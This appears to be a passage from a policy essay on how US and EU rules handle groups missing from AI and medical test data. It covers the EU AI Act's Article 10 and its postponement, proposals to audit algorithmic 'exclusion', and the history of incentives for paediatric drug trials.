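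Supporters of the order argue that sex is a biological fact that medicine needs to record accurately. Sex is useful in medical records, but researchers also need gender identity to identify most transgender patients.

The FDA also removed web pages on recruiting more diverse participants for clinical studies. One contained June 2024 draft guidance on "diversity action plans", in which sponsors of certain drug and device studies set targets for enrolling underrepresented groups and explain how they will meet them. Congress made these plans mandatory in 2022, but only for studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The FDA missed the June 2025 deadline for that guidance, so the law still stands but sponsors do not yet have to submit plans.

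The campaign group Doctors for America sued over the removal of health pages and datasets. In February 2025 a federal judge, John Bates, ordered agencies to restore them for the time being, and in July he ruled that the removals had been unlawful. The ruling protected existing information but didn't require agencies to keep asking about gender identity, so it does little for future datasets.

In another case, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had illegally cancelled grants for research on subjects such as gender identity and diversity. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the NIH keep withholding the money while the case continued, mainly because claims for payment probably belonged in a different court. A different five-to-four majority left in place the judge's decision striking down the policy documents behind the cancellations.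 Researchers who had planned to recruit members of missing groups could therefore remain without funding even after the policy was struck down.

These changes don't forbid companies from testing their products on transgender people or people with darker skin. The oximeter draft is partly protected because it sorts volunteers mainly by measured skin colour. The AI draft, which the FDA published 13 days before the executive order, may be more exposed because it lists gender among its subgroups. The FDA may well remove that word from the final version.

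### Representative data in the EU

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers, whom it calls providers. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in many medical devices. Under Article 10, providers must use training, validation and test data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

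Providers must also take account of where and in what setting a system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A company that sells Finnish-trained skin-cancer software in Portugal would have to consider whether Portuguese patients and clinics differ from Finnish ones in ways that matter. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a provider has met this requirement if it trained and tested the system on data from the setting where it will be used. This gives companies a reason to collect local data, but data from Portuguese hospitals could still include hardly any patients with dark skin.

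The Act is less clear about groups that the provider can't sample. Providers must identify data gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. They could recruit people in another country or work with a patient organisation. They could also narrow the intended purpose and describe the limitation in the instructions for use, which must give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of people per group or specify what happens if a gap remains after a reasonable effort.

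A strict reading would keep some useful tools off the market because a few hundred potential users are hard to find, while a loose one would let a provider write "not for use on patients with condition X" after a token effort to recruit them. A regulator could reduce both problems by asking for a record of whom the provider approached and why recruitment failed. A provider could then more easily justify having no data on people with a rare genetic condition than having no data on women.

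Providers may also need sensitive data to find out who is missing. Article 10 lets them use information such as race or health to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't enough, and only with safeguards such as deleting it afterwards. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a recent amendment extends the legal basis for some such processing. This removes one reason company lawyers gave for not checking who is missing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hand over the information.

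The same amendment also postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices and other regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply weren't ready.

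A delay is reasonable if companies would otherwise have guessed at what "sufficiently representative" means. But for another 16 months, applicants from groups that a credit model has never been tested on can't rely on Article 10. Patients are somewhat better protected, because EU medical-device law already requires clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose and patients.

The body-fat scale that prompted Albert and Delano's definition would probably fall outside the Act, because a simple regression formula may not count as AI and home fitness products aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

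### Adding exclusion to the list of harms

Tucker proposes changing the wording of laws against algorithmic bias. Her main example is the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023, a Senate bill that would have required federal agencies to report on how they reduce "bias, discrimination, and other harms". She would add the word "exclusion" and have auditors identify people for whom an algorithm lacks the data to make a prediction. She suggests similar additions to the EU's AI Act.

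She expects the cost to companies to be modest, because they would document existing failures and wouldn't have to collect new data. Her proposal covers only predictions that would benefit the person, and it exempts people who choose not to leave a digital trail. These limits address much of the worry about surveillance, but they are hard to apply. An auditor who sees a missing credit history can't easily tell whether the person avoided credit cards on principle or couldn't get one.

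American credit scores usually count mortgage payments but not rent, so they leave out evidence that many tenants pay their bills on time. Tucker suggests that a credit agency could document such gaps by telling applicants which missing data might have changed its decision. Adding the data is more expensive than disclosing that it is missing. One company charges tenants $5 a month to report their rent, and Tucker acknowledges that forcing landlords to report it could raise rents and that the benefits for the accuracy of scores are unknown.

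Tucker does not recommend what should happen after an audit finds exclusion. Her wording also covers only exclusion as she defines it, so her audit would find nothing wrong with a body-fat scale that gives every user a number.

Legislators could cover both by defining exclusion to include a group's absence from the system's test data. This would be harder to enforce, because a developer would have to compare the people in its test data with the people who use its product, and it has no labels for many groups in either set.

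Neither the 2023 bill nor the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025, which Tucker also discusses, mentions exclusion. The 2023 bill expired with that Congress. The 2025 bill would have the Federal Trade Commission oversee algorithms that make important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Labels, and what happened with children's medicines

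A law could also require a label that names the groups on whom nobody has tested a system. A similar 2024 rule from the US federal health department requires makers of certified health-records software to show doctors basic facts about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended patients and how representative the training data was. If there is no information about fairness in outside data, the software must show that too. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

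A label like this costs little and doesn't keep anyone from using the tool, but it can take the place of testing, as warnings on children's medicines did for decades.

American law eventually moved the burden in two steps. From 1997, Congress gave companies six more months without competition from generic versions if they carried out studies in children that the FDA had requested. In 2003 it also gave the FDA power to require such studies for many new drugs. Since then, companies have added information about children to the labels of more than 1,000 medicines. Some results were surprising. Children aged three and four, for example, need more of the epilepsy drug gabapentin per kilogram of body weight than older children do, so doctors who scaled down the dose by weight would have given them too little.

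The reward was expensive, and patients and insurers paid for it through higher prices. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007) estimated that, after paying for the trials, companies' returns from the extra six months of exclusivity on nine drugs ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a profit of $507.9 million. Returns varied this much because the reward depended on how well a drug sold to adults rather than on how much children needed it.

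The 2003 law also lets the FDA waive the requirement if the studies would be impossible or highly impractical, for instance because there are too few patients. The company has to justify the waiver, so leaving a group untested at least requires a reason that an official has accepted. The same approach could work for high-risk AI. A developer would test the groups for which there was a specific reason to expect a difference, apply for a waiver where it couldn't, and name the untested groups on the label.

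Unlike drug makers, most AI developers don't have a patent monopoly that Congress could extend. A regulator would need to offer another reward, such as the quick review and public listing that the FDA has offered oximeter makers, or require the testing. Testing a finished classifier on 59 people with known outcomes should usually cost far less than a drug trial in children, so a smaller incentive might be enough.
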